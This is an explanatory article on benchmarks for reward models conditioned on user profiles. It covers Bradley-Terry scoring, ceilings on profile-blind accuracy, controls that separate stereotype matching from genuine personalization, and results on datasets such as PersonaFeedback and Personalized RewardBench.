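# Benchmarks for reward models conditioned on user profiles and stated preferences

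## Reward models, user profiles and the form of the tests

A reward model scores or compares answers to a prompt. Developers of AI assistants fit one to a sample of human choices and use it to grade answers during training, because people cannot read them all. Most reward models give an answer the same score whoever asked the question. Some newer test sets add a user profile, meaning any text about one user (attributes, stated preferences, past messages or a summary of them), and check whether the model ranks answers as that user would. A model may score well on such a test because it used the profile, because the preferred answer was better regardless of the user, or because that answer suited people of the user's general type.

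### From choices to scores

Training starts from preference pairs. Someone compares two answers to one prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard recipe for turning such pairs into scores, which rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person chooses A at

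P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 0.8. The gap is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person would choose A 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), summed over all pairs. For this pair, the penalty is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B. If the person chose B, the training step moves the two scores closer together.

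The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 102.3 and 100.8 give 82%, as does any other pair 1.5 points apart. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the score as an absolute measurement.

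Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. In Best-of-N sampling, they leave the assistant unchanged, have it draft N answers, and keep the highest-scoring one.

Some reward models produce a verdict in words instead of a number. A generative reward model usually reads both answers together, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to do the same job without special training. The order of the two answers can affect the verdict of either kind. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) piloted a Chinese test built on user logs and found that swapping the order changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

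A reward model's format can affect its accuracy a good deal. Hong and colleagues trained two reward models from the same base model on the same kind of user choice, and gave neither a profile. The Bradley-Terry version picked the user's preferred answer 59.5% of the time, and the side-by-side generative version did so 76.9% of the time.

### The tests that leave the user out

Those percentages are pairwise accuracies, the share of preference pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer higher. Guessing scores 50%. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reflect confidence, so a model that gives the preferred answer a 51% chance scores the same as one that gives it 99%.

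RewardBench, the most widely used general benchmark for reward models, works this way. Its successor, RewardBench 2, makes the task harder. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on instructing LLM judges, describes RewardBench items as having a prompt and two answers, and nearly all RewardBench 2 items as having one chosen answer and three rejected ones. The model must rank the chosen answer first among the four, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Test designers call this format Best-of-N too, though here the winning answer is used only to score the reward model. A model that prefers the chosen answer to any one rejected answer 80% of the time would rank it first among the four only about 51% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent.

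RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. None of the prompts describes a user. Malik and colleagues deliberately tested correctness instead, because human preference labels reflect particular people's tastes, and a benchmark built on them would treat those tastes as the target for everyone.

The ties domain is the clearest example of what this leaves out. Its questions, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. A reward model scores well if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer over another. That is sensible for a general benchmark, but a personalization benchmark is meant to test exactly these cases, where two answers are both acceptable and something about the user should decide between them.

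### What a single score does to disagreement

A reward model with no information about users has to give each answer one score, even when people disagree about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats the labeler's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but is not given to the model, and proves that Bradley-Terry training then orders answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to the alternatives.

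Suppose 100 users rank three answers, one short, one medium and one long. Forty-five prefer short, then medium, then long. Another 45 have the reverse order, and the remaining ten prefer medium, then short, then long. If every pair is compared equally often, medium beats short for 55 users and beats long for 55, so its Borda count is 0.55. Short gets 0.50 and long gets 0.45. The reward model therefore ranks the medium answer first for everyone, although only ten users do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that later training then shifts the assistant's output toward answers with higher Borda scores.

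A reward model can beat a coin flip on a benchmark without any information about the users. With the same numbers, this reward model always picks the short response over the long one and is right for 55 of the 100 users.

Personalized alignment tries to replace the single score with one that depends on the user. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem by giving each user u a hidden reward function R_u that assigns a value to every answer. Researchers see only which of two answers the user picked. From a small set of these picks, often 5 to 15, they try to estimate R_u in a way that predicts the user's later picks. They test the estimate by measuring its pairwise accuracy on those later picks.

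One difficulty is that there are few examples per user. Another is that the examples show what a user chose but not why. Someone who picked the longer of two recipes may like detail, or may just have had the ingredients for that one.

### Getting the profile into the model

An LLM judge is easy to condition on a user profile because the profile can be added to the prompt as text. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a prompt template with slots for the current question, the user's past posts, and answers A and B. They instruct the judge to pick the answer that best fits the preferences shown in those posts, and to give short reasoning followed by a letter.

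A profile is harder to use with a reward model that outputs a number. A researcher can put the profile before the question, but a standard reward model has been trained only on questions and answers, without a user's old posts in front of them. Ma and colleagues found that adding raw posts lowered accuracy. They got better results by having an intermediate model turn the posts into a list of what the user probably wanted from the answer, then giving that list to the reward model.

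Other methods encode a user's past choices as numbers. Variational preference learning (VPL) compresses the choices into a vector that the reward model takes as an extra input. Group preference optimization (GPO) feeds the encoded choices to a small network that predicts the next choice.

The pluralistic alignment framework (PAL) learns a few prototype preferences, each a vector, and describes every user as a mixture of them. In Ryan and colleagues' description, user i has non-negative weights w that sum to 1, the user's "ideal point" is the weighted sum of the prototypes, and the reward for an answer is the dot product of that point with the answer's vector.

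Suppose there are two prototypes, as in Ryan and colleagues' runs. A short answer scores 2.0 on the first prototype and 0 on the second, and a long answer scores 0.5 and 1.5. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives the short answer 1.6 and the long one 0.7. With the weights reversed, the short answer gets 0.4 and the long one 1.3. It is the same model and the same two answers, and the ranking flips. (Real prototypes come out of training without labels such as "likes brevity", so it is much harder to check what they stand for.)

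### What the profile holds, and who supplies the label

The user information in these tests differs a lot in how directly it bears on an answer.

| Kind of information | Example | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic or behavioral attributes | Age band, region, schooling, type of device | What a person like this might want |
| Stated preferences | A sentence or two on what the user wants from an assistant | Whether the wish applies to this request |
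| Past messages or choices | Earlier questions, or earlier picks between two answers | What the user wants, and whether it applies |
| Summaries | Notes or a short persona that a model wrote from the history | Whether the summary is right and whether it applies |

The profiles in Hong and colleagues' work fall almost entirely in the top row. Each profile codes a user on seven facets: feedback habits, age, device tier, how heavily the person uses AI, life stage, region and schooling. A program then turns the code into a persona, a short description of a person. One persona describes a well-educated working-age adult in a big city who has a high-end phone or computer, uses AI tools often and tends to be critical of answers. It doesn't state what kind of answers the person wants. A reward model can use it only through an assumption about what such people like, which may be wrong for this user.

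A stated preference such as "keep it short" doesn't require such a belief. PRISM, a dataset of real users' conversations and ratings, includes something close to stated preferences, because its participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model before they started.

Past messages contain more detail but are messier, and a person or model has to find the few that matter. Ma and colleagues retrieve ten earlier posts for each question. Summaries shorten the input but add a step that can introduce errors. Ryan and colleagues tried two kinds of summary. One was a running list of one to five notes from each past interaction, modeled on ChatGPT's memory feature. The other was a persona that a model wrote after guessing why the user had made their earlier choices.

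Every test item also needs a label for the preferred answer, and here the main divide is whether the user was involved. A first-person label records a choice by the user whose preference it is. Ryan and colleagues use labels of this kind, from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. So do Hong and colleagues, with a complication. Some of their labels come from users who picked between two answers on screen. Others come from users who asked for a new answer to the same prompt, and there the researchers assume that the later answer pleased the user more. (Hong and colleagues use the terms in another sense, calling their simulated user "first-person" and their reward model "third-person".)

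A third-person label is another person's or a model's judgment of what the described user would prefer. In *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), where most users are invented, nine evaluators put themselves in the persona's place, and the majority's choice became the label.

Both kinds of label have flaws. Users misclick, and they often choose an answer because it is correct, not because it suits them personally. Third-person labels probably have a worse problem for testing personalization. An evaluator who reads "retired teacher, lives in a village" relies on general beliefs about such people, and a language model has learned much the same beliefs from its training text. The evaluator and the model can therefore agree perfectly even when both are wrong about the actual person.

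### One item from start to finish

In one item, which Ma and colleagues print in full, a real user asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The profile consists of the user's earlier posts, which Ma and colleagues summarize as covering communication with the supervisor, loss of interest in the research, a wish to bring in computing, reliance on the supervisor for guidance, and trouble with motivation.

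Behind the item stands a list of rubric aspects, each a written criterion that an answer should meet for this particular user. There are five here:

- the effect of the supervisor's guidance on motivation
- a comparison of the proposed methods
- communication with the supervisor
- a middle ground or alternative approach
- the effect on productivity and data collection

The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers. Each time, it was given the user's posts and a limit of 100 words. Its instructions presented the rubric aspects as things the user hoped to see when it wrote the chosen answer, and presented aspects to avoid when it wrote the rejected one. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor, whom the user had earlier described as supportive, and bringing a proposal to move toward the newest of the project's three disciplines. The rejected answer recommends much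 the same change of direction and mentions details from the user's history, including ethnomusicology and open-source ethics, but leaves out the talk with the supervisor.

The label is based on how the answers were made. It counts as third-person because the user never saw either answer, although its criteria come from needs the user had expressed.

Ma and colleagues run models that output numbers on each answer separately. An item counts as a hit if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one, for example 1.9 against 1.1, and a tie counts as a miss. A judge instead gets both answers in random order and has to give the letter of the better one. In the ordinary test, the reward model does not receive the rubric, because the rubric would largely reveal the answer. Pairwise accuracy is the share of hits across all 2,830 items.

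A tester can run the item with or without the profile, and Ma and colleagues' main comparison leaves the profile out. A model could still choose the right answer on this item. Ma and colleagues note that talking to one's supervisor is ordinary professional good sense, which a general reward model may favor for any student. Even more simply, a model could choose the answer that addresses the user's question, since the user asked whether to tell the supervisor and only the chosen answer responds to that.

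## How a test can tell reading the profile from guessing

A reward model could get the PhD item right because nearly any user would prefer the chosen answer, because that answer suits PhD students in general, or because something this user wrote makes it the better answer for them. Pairwise accuracy counts all three cases as correct. Only the third is genuine conditioning, in which the ranking changes with the profile's information about this individual when that information is relevant to the request. The second is stereotype matching, which ranks answers by what people like the user supposedly want. *Learning Personalized Attribute Preference via Multi-task AUC Optimization* (2019) makes the same three-way distinction, splitting its model of each person's judgments into a consensus part, a part shared with similar users and a personal part.

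### Ceilings on guessing

If a share p of users prefer the first answer in a pair, a model that doesn't see the profile can do no better than pick the answer most users prefer, which is correct for max(p, 1 − p) of them. The highest possible profile-blind accuracy (pairwise accuracy without the profile) is therefore the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all the pairs in a test.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two real comparisons that show how much agreement can vary. In one, 22 people split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip. In the other, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. If those votes reflect the wider population, the accuracy ceiling without the profile is 50% for the first pair, 100% for the second, and 75% for a test made of just these two,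 so a profile can help only with the road trip pair.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive the ceilings from a game. A player picks one of two answers, and a randomly drawn user judges it. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers the first answer. A player who picks before the user is drawn can please the user with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) at best, where E is the average over users. A player who sees the user first can reach E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. If all users lean the same way, the two are equal, so knowing the user doesn't help.

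A model that knows only which group the user belongs to has a ceiling somewhere between these. For each pair it is

Σ w_g × max(p_g, 1 − p_g)

where w_g is group g's share of the users and p_g is the share of that group preferring the first answer.

Here is an example with 100 users, one request, and a choice between a short answer and a detailed one. Forty of the 50 engineers want the short answer, and 40 of the 50 teachers want the detailed one. The other ten in each group are counter-typical users, whose preference differs from their group's usual one. Every profile gives the user's occupation and a sentence stating which kind of answer they want.

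| How the model chooses | All 100 users | 80 typical users | 20 counter-typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By occupation | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| By stated preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a benchmark reported only the first column of results, the occupation-based model would look fairly well personalized, because it beats the profile-blind ceiling by 30 points. But it fails for every user whose occupation is misleading.

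If the profiles gave only the occupation, though, no model could score above 80%, and relying on occupation would be sensible. So a test can detect genuine conditioning only if its profiles contain information about the individual that the group doesn't imply.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied survey answers rather than reward models. Seven language models answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey for each of 1,000 real respondents, with and without the respondent's demographic profile. The profile raised the correlation between the model's answers and the respondents' own for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. But for 83% of respondents, the answers of the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-72B, were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's demographic group than the respondent's own answers were. Another member of the group would be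 closer than the respondent about 50% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose because the models moved their predictions toward the group average. That seems right, and it shows that a gain from adding a profile doesn't require any knowledge of the individual. It's less clear that the models did anything wrong, since a good predictor given only attributes such as age, education and job should answer near the middle of the group. Moving answers away from the group average also doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the person's own. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a conversation instead of a list of attributes, the share of respondents for whom its answers were closer to the group's typical ones fell from 81% to 32%, but the correlation with respondents' real answers also fell, from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57.

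### When each pair has only one user

Calculating these ceilings requires several users' opinions of the same pair. Many tests, including Ma and colleagues' Personalized RewardBench, have only one opinion per pair, so p is unknown. A label of "short" might match the preference of 99% of users or of 10%, and a single either-or judgment can't show which. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) makes this point about ordinary reward-model training.

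If a test matches each response pair with only one user, no pair appears with two opposite labels, so a model that never sees the profile could in principle score 100%. A current model's low score without the profile doesn't rule this out, because a better model might score higher. The request itself may also reveal part of the profile. For example, a model could infer from an engineering question that the user is an engineer, then rely on a stereotype of engineers to guess which response the user prefers.

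A test designer can lower the highest score a model can get without reading the profile by using every pair twice, with opposite correct answers. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built their Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets this way in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the items. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion, the correct choice is the essay that draws on nutrition and history, and under the other, it is the essay that covers the effect on the food industry.

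On RPR, nine models scored between 49% and 52% without the criterion and between 68% and 98.5% with it. The top score came from a model that Pitis and colleagues had trained on similar items. GPT-4 Turbo went from 50% to 90%. On Preference Bench, an earlier test that also supplies a criterion, GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without the criterion and 86.0% with it, so only its RPR score is evidence that it used the criterion.

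A benchmark can hide a similar difference by reporting profile-blind accuracy only as an average over users. Pitis and colleagues also invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test items as each user would. Without a profile, their own reward model agreed with the labels 78% of the time for one user and 31% for another, and the average for all five was 53%. With the profiles, it reached 92% and 82% for the same two users. The profile added 14 points for the first user and about 50 for the second, even though the second user's final score was lower.

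### Removing, scrambling and swapping the profile

Each way of guessing can be tested for with its own control. In the table below, the labels are always those of the original 100 users, and only the profile shown to the model changes.

| What the model sees | Model going by occupation | Model going by stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own profile | 80% | 100% |
| No profile | 50% | 50% |
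| A random user's profile | 50% | 50% |
| The profile of a random user with the same occupation | 80% | 68% |
| The user's own profile, counter-typical users only | 0% | 100% |

Testing a model with the profile removed gives its profile-blind accuracy. If the score barely changes, the profile contributed little. If the score drops, the model was using something in the profile. Both models in the table drop to 50%, however, so this test can't distinguish stereotype matching from genuine conditioning on the profile.

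Removing the profile also shortens the input and changes its format, which can shift a reward model's scores for reasons unrelated to the user. Scrambling controls for this by keeping the amount and kind of text but breaking its link to any real person, for instance by assembling a profile from sentences taken from many users. A model that does as well with the scrambled text as with the real profile is benefiting from extra text, not from information about the user. Shuffling the words of one profile is a weaker control, because a remaining word such as "short" can still hint at what the user prefers. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, genuine profile matching accounted for 66% of the effect of adding a profile among users who often gave feedback, but only 34% among silent users.

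A blunter control replaces the context with an instruction that should reverse the ranking. Pitis and colleagues told models to look for bad examples and give poor answers higher ratings. Llama 3 Instruct 8B still favored the ordinarily preferred answer on 86.5% of Preference Bench pairs, so it was largely ignoring an explicit instruction.

Swapping in another user's profile best tests whether a model uses stated preferences when both users belong to the same group but want different things. Suppose engineers typically ask for short answers and teachers for detailed ones. If a typical teacher's profile replaces a typical engineer's, a model that relies on occupation will switch from the short answer to the detailed one, and so will a model that relies on stated preferences. If the swap is instead between two engineers, one who wants short answers and one who wants detail, only the model that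 relies on stated preferences will switch.

The same thing happens if the tester shuffles all the profiles within each occupation. The occupation-based model stays at 80% because it uses only occupation. The model that uses stated preferences falls to 68% because it now follows the preferences of a different engineer or teacher. This drop below the occupation-based model's score is the pattern to look for.

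Scoring counter-typical users separately needs no altered profiles, but there have to be enough of these users. In the example, they make up a fifth of the sample. If they made up half, guessing from occupation would score 50% overall instead of 80%. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which studies the unsupported guesses that language models make about users, balances its sample in this way, with 50 personas that fit a stereotype, 50 that go against one and 50 neutral ones. The rate of unsupported inferences was 44.8% for personas that fit a stereotype and 37.0% for those that went against one, and all 12 models had a higher rate for the first group, so the overall rate depends on the mix of personas in the sample.

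This control covers only the groups the tester thought of. An engineer over 60 who wants detail is unusual for an engineer but may be typical for that age, in which case a model that guesses from age would pass.

These controls also don't test whether a model ignores the profile when it doesn't apply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a user who once asked for explanations suited to their profession but now wants a general overview. A model that kept applying the old preference could pass every swap and still rank the answers wrongly. Testing for this would require requests to which the stated preference doesn't apply, so that changing the preference should not change the ranking.

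### How much disagreement there is to explain

A profile can raise accuracy only on pairs of responses that users disagree about. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this disagreement in three datasets. The users in P-SOUPS are invented and have opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. TL;DR contains human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, and the paper uses those from the five most active annotators. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users.

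| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users depart from the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

If every user judges every pair, the average of the last column over users is the profile-blind ceiling. On TL;DR, a model that always followed the majority would be right more than 80% of the time. That figure probably overstates agreement with the majority somewhat, because each annotator's own vote counts toward it. Even five people flipping coins would each match the majority 69% of the time. On Personal-LLM, one simulated user agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so random choices would suit that user better than a reward model that followed the majority.

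Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between an unpersonalized reward model's accuracy and the users' own consistency. Their training results fit this idea. Personalized methods gained most on P-SOUPS and little on TL;DR, and they differed from one another by up to 36% where users strongly disagreed.

The gains sometimes came with lower accuracy on other tasks, which Dong and colleagues call the personalization tax. They further trained a reward model, already trained for safety and reasoning, on individual users' preferences. Its accuracy on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench fell by up to 20% after training on the two synthetic datasets, but hardly changed after training on TL;DR. A personalization score alone would not show this loss.

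### How often users disagree with themselves

Intra-user consistency, or how often a user makes the same choice when asked again, sets the upper limit for personalization. Dong and colleagues could not measure it for people because the TL;DR data had no repeated judgments. Their synthetic users are perfectly consistent by construction. They suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, but that figure comes from a reliability coefficient for questionnaires, which isn't on the same scale as pairwise accuracy.

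*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small but direct measurement of how often people repeat their own choices. Ten people judged 75 pairs of AI answers to their own past questions, then judged them again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They favored the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better.

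These rates limit how accurate any model can be, however much it knows about the user. If someone picks the first answer with probability q each time they see a pair, their choices on two occasions match with probability q² + (1 − q)², and the best possible prediction is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). If q is the same for every pair, a match rate of 0.68 gives q = 0.8 and a maximum accuracy of 80%. If people are certain about some pairs and completely undecided about others, the maximum can be as low as 68%.

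For the "much better" pairs, the same calculation gives a ceiling between 74% and 85%. The best reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* scored 72.8% on such pairs, so it may already be near the ceiling. The ceiling estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people. It may also be too low, since participants could answer "about the same" and some mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

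Repeated judgments from each person also show why a group is evenly split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one anonymous forced choice per person cannot show this. A 50–50 result could come from two firm camps, from people who each waver, or from people who have no preference but have to pick one. A good profile could raise accuracy from 50% to 100% if there are two firm camps, but no profile could help in the other two cases.

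To separate lasting disagreement from wavering, Saravanan and colleagues code the two choices as +1 and −1 and let m be a user's average choice on a pair. The variance of m across users, τ, is the persistent disagreement. They show that

(disagreement between two users) − (disagreement of a user with themselves) = τ / 2

If everyone in the engineers and teachers example chooses against their own stated wish one time in ten, two randomly drawn users disagree 50% of the time, and a user disagrees with their own earlier choice 18% of the time. The gap is 0.32, so τ is 0.64, out of a maximum of 1. Going by stated preference now scores 90% and going by occupation 74%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 16. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data. The formula also assumes that a user's two choices are independent, so someone who remembers their earlier choice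 will look more consistent than they are.

Inconsistent choices also make the test on counter-typical users less reliable. With the same error rate, 13 of the 50 engineers would choose the detailed answer, but four of those 13 prefer short ones. If a tester identified counter-typical users by that single choice, a model that followed every stated preference would score only 69% on these 13 engineers. Identifying counter-typical users by stated preference or repeated choices avoids much of this problem.

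Recommender-system researchers found the same limit earlier and called it the magic barrier. *Understand your Users* (2025) describes it as the point where noise stops a system's accuracy from improving. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) scored three recommenders against repeated ratings of the same items by the same users, and found that their ranking could change from one round of ratings to the next. Small differences between reward models near this limit are probably no more reliable than those rankings.

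### Personal rankings of whole models

Noise is also a problem for some of the most striking evidence that users differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked up to 20 AI models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes, then correlated each user's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts scores after each comparison, but 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, where 57% of users fell below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most people.

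That may be too strong. The average user had asked 59 questions, or about six comparisons per model if spread evenly over 20 models. With so few votes, even someone with perfectly average tastes would produce an unreliable ranking. Bradley-Terry scores can also become extreme when a model has won or lost all of its few comparisons, while an Elo score moves by at most 32 points per vote. So the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 may reflect how the two formulas handle sparse data more than it reflects users' tastes. Ranking the models separately from each half of a user's votes would show how much of a personal ranking is reproducible. The confidence intervals that Gârbacea and colleagues report don't measure this, because they are for the average correlation across users.

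A user's ranking of models can be reproducible without reflecting a personal preference between answers. Someone who mostly asks for code will vote for models that write good code, but anyone else who saw the same pairs might vote the same way. Two users could rank the models very differently because they ask for different things, and still agree on every pair of answers. A user profile would then add nothing to a reward model's accuracy.

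Gârbacea and colleagues found that a user's topics and writing style helped to predict their ranking. Compared with giving everyone the average ranking, the error was 35% lower for Elo rankings and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry rankings. They chose the predictor's settings using its error on the same 18 users they tested it on, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

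## Tests with invented users

Real users contradict themselves, and most tests collect only one opinion on each pair of answers. Test designers can avoid both problems by inventing users, who can judge any number of answers and give the same verdict every time. Designers can also put whatever the test needs into the profiles. However, there is no real user to ask whether a label is right.

Researchers often don't say which real people their invented users represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers that used synthetic personas with language models, all from leading AI and language-processing venues. Only 35% discussed how representative the personas were, and 43% aimed at a "general population" without specifying it further. The review also found poor ecological validity, meaning that the experiments did not resemble real users and real use closely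 enough for the results to generalize to them.

### From 20 real profiles to 8,298 pairs

Tao and colleagues began PersonaFeedback with the profiles of 20 real people, which covered demographics, personality type, occupation and relationships. They recombined these elements and added habits, such as diet, shopping, travel and favorite software, to produce 1,700 personas. Human annotators removed personas that were contradictory, idealized or stereotyped. The benchmark uses 200 hand-picked personas, and the other 1,500 went into training data for reward models.

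For the persona-specific questions, one of two kinds, a language model picked out social media posts, reviews and forum content that the persona might be interested in. A second step inferred traits from a random sample of this material, and a third step wrote a question that someone with those traits might ask. If a question gave away the persona's characteristics, a model rephrased it. People then removed unnatural questions, such as one about using gardening knowledge to optimize software architecture.

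The general questions came from ShareGPT-Chinese, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Tao and colleagues narrowed 30,000 questions to 1,600 open-ended ones and matched these to personas by occupation, background or personality. The matching makes the questions more realistic, but it also means a model can infer something about the user from the question alone.

A model then wrote three answers to each question. It was given the relevant parts of the persona for one answer, a persona with 80% of its content hidden for another, and only the question for the third. The nine evaluators voted for the answer that was most helpful and best fitted the persona.

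The easy tier pairs this winner with an answer that is more general or doesn't match the persona. For the other two tiers, four language models rewrote answers to create a pool of similar quality, and the nine evaluators judged random pairs from the pool. Tao and colleagues sorted these pairs by Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. They put pairs above 0.6 in the medium tier and pairs between 0.4 and 0.6 in the hard tier, and dropped the rest.

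Those cutoffs appear to allow at most one dissenter among the nine evaluators. Fleiss's kappa normally describes a whole set of items, but for a single pair of answers, with chance agreement at 50%, it equals 2P − 1, where P is the share of evaluator pairs who agree. Nine evaluators form 36 pairs. If the vote is 9–0, all 36 agree and kappa is 1. If it is 8–1, 28 agree and kappa is 0.56. If it is 7–2, 22 agree and kappa is 0.22. On this reading, the medium tier contains unanimous votes and the hard tier contains votes with one dissenter.

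### Scores on PersonaFeedback

In the main test, the model gets the persona, the question and both answers. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for some of the models, along with two simple scores explained below.

| | Specific, easy | Specific, medium | Specific, hard | All 8,298 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 90.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| o3-mini (judge) | 91.8 | 77.5 | 68.6 | 79.9 |
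| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 85.2 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 79.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 74.7 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | 54.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 64.8 |
| Verbosity score alone | 84 | 70 | 61 | about 72 |
| Helpfulness score alone | 78 | 71 | 65 | about 71 |

Ten models scored between 79.0% and 80.0%. With 8,298 pairs, the margin of error on a score near 80% is about 0.9 points, so their order means little. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary chat models, and Tao and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning doesn't by itself produce better personalization. Size did help. Qwen2.5 rose from 71.4% with 7 billion parameters to 77.6% with 32 billion. (All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the scores say little about current ones.)

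INF-ORM, the best of the reward models, ranked first on RewardBench at the time. Tao and colleagues report that reward models perform poorly on persona-specific questions, but the shortfall is mostly in the easy tier. INF-ORM trails GPT-4.1 by five points in the easy tier and leads it by one point in the hard tier. Easy pairs often combine a personalized answer with a generic one, while hard pairs usually contain two personalized answers of similar quality. One would expect this pattern from reward models that score general quality and make little use of the persona, although the scores alone can't confirm that explanation.

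Tao and colleagues also tested reasoning and chat models with the persona, with retrieved pieces of the persona's stored content, and with neither. The models did best with the persona on every task. With retrieval, they usually did about as well as with no user information. This is decent evidence that these models used the persona, but removing it can't show whether they actually conditioned on the user or matched a stereotype. The comparison doesn't include the dedicated reward models, so their accuracy without a profile remains unknown.

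Retrieval's low scores may be due more to the test than to retrieval itself. The model that wrote the personalized answers used the persona, and the evaluators judged against it, but the stored content only hints at what the persona states. Tao and colleagues give the example of a user from Northeast China who asks what to eat after skiing. The retrieved content mentioned a fat-loss diet but not the user's origin, so the model could not allow for the cold climate and regional eating habits. Yet the diet may be the more personal fact. Advice based on where someone comes from assumes they eat what people there usually eat, which is stereotyping unless the user has said they do.

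### What else could produce a good score

Tao and colleagues ran a check that provides a rough substitute for the missing profile-blind scores. They had a reward model called QRM rate every answer on five general qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity, and counted how often the correct answer got the higher rating. In easy persona-specific pairs, the correct answer was rated more verbose 84% of the time, and only one of the seven reward models, INF-ORM, beat that figure. A model should not need the persona to measure verbosity, since it is a property of the text.

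This happens because an answer that incorporates a person's habits tends to be longer than one that doesn't. In the other tiers, Tao and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep the word count unchanged, and the accuracy of the verbosity score fell to 70% and 61%. This makes the hard tier better evidence of personalization. Even there, choosing by the helpfulness rating alone gives the right answer 65% of the time, while the best model on these pairs, DeepSeek-R1, reached 71.3%.

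Some pairs may not involve personalization. When a model had to make an answer worse, its instructions let it make the answer either less personal or vaguer. Any careful reader would reject a vague answer, whoever the user was. A printed example from the easy tier has a similar flaw. The user asks what to consider for their health. The chosen answer recommends warming up before exercise and standing up every 45 minutes, while the rejected one recommends planning the day and putting urgent tasks first, which doesn't address health.

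A printed hard example is much better in this respect. Both answers to a question about staying healthy on a busy schedule are full of personal details. One mentions 5:30 a.m. interval training, an Apple Watch and a favorite tapas restaurant, and the other mentions morning runs, a café near the hotel and airport lounges. Without the persona, it's hard to tell which details belong to this user.

A different concern is that, among pairs the persona doesn't settle, removing the disputed ones mostly leaves those with a conventional answer. Suppose 95% of all possible evaluators would choose the same answer for a persona. Nine of them would vote 9–0 or 8–1 about 93% of the time, so the pair would probably stay in the benchmark. If only 60% would choose the same answer, the pair would stay about 7% of the time. Evaluators can agree because the persona settles the matter, as it does if it names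 the tapas restaurant, or because they share an idea of what such a person wants. When the persona doesn't settle the matter and their ideas differ, the pair is usually removed.

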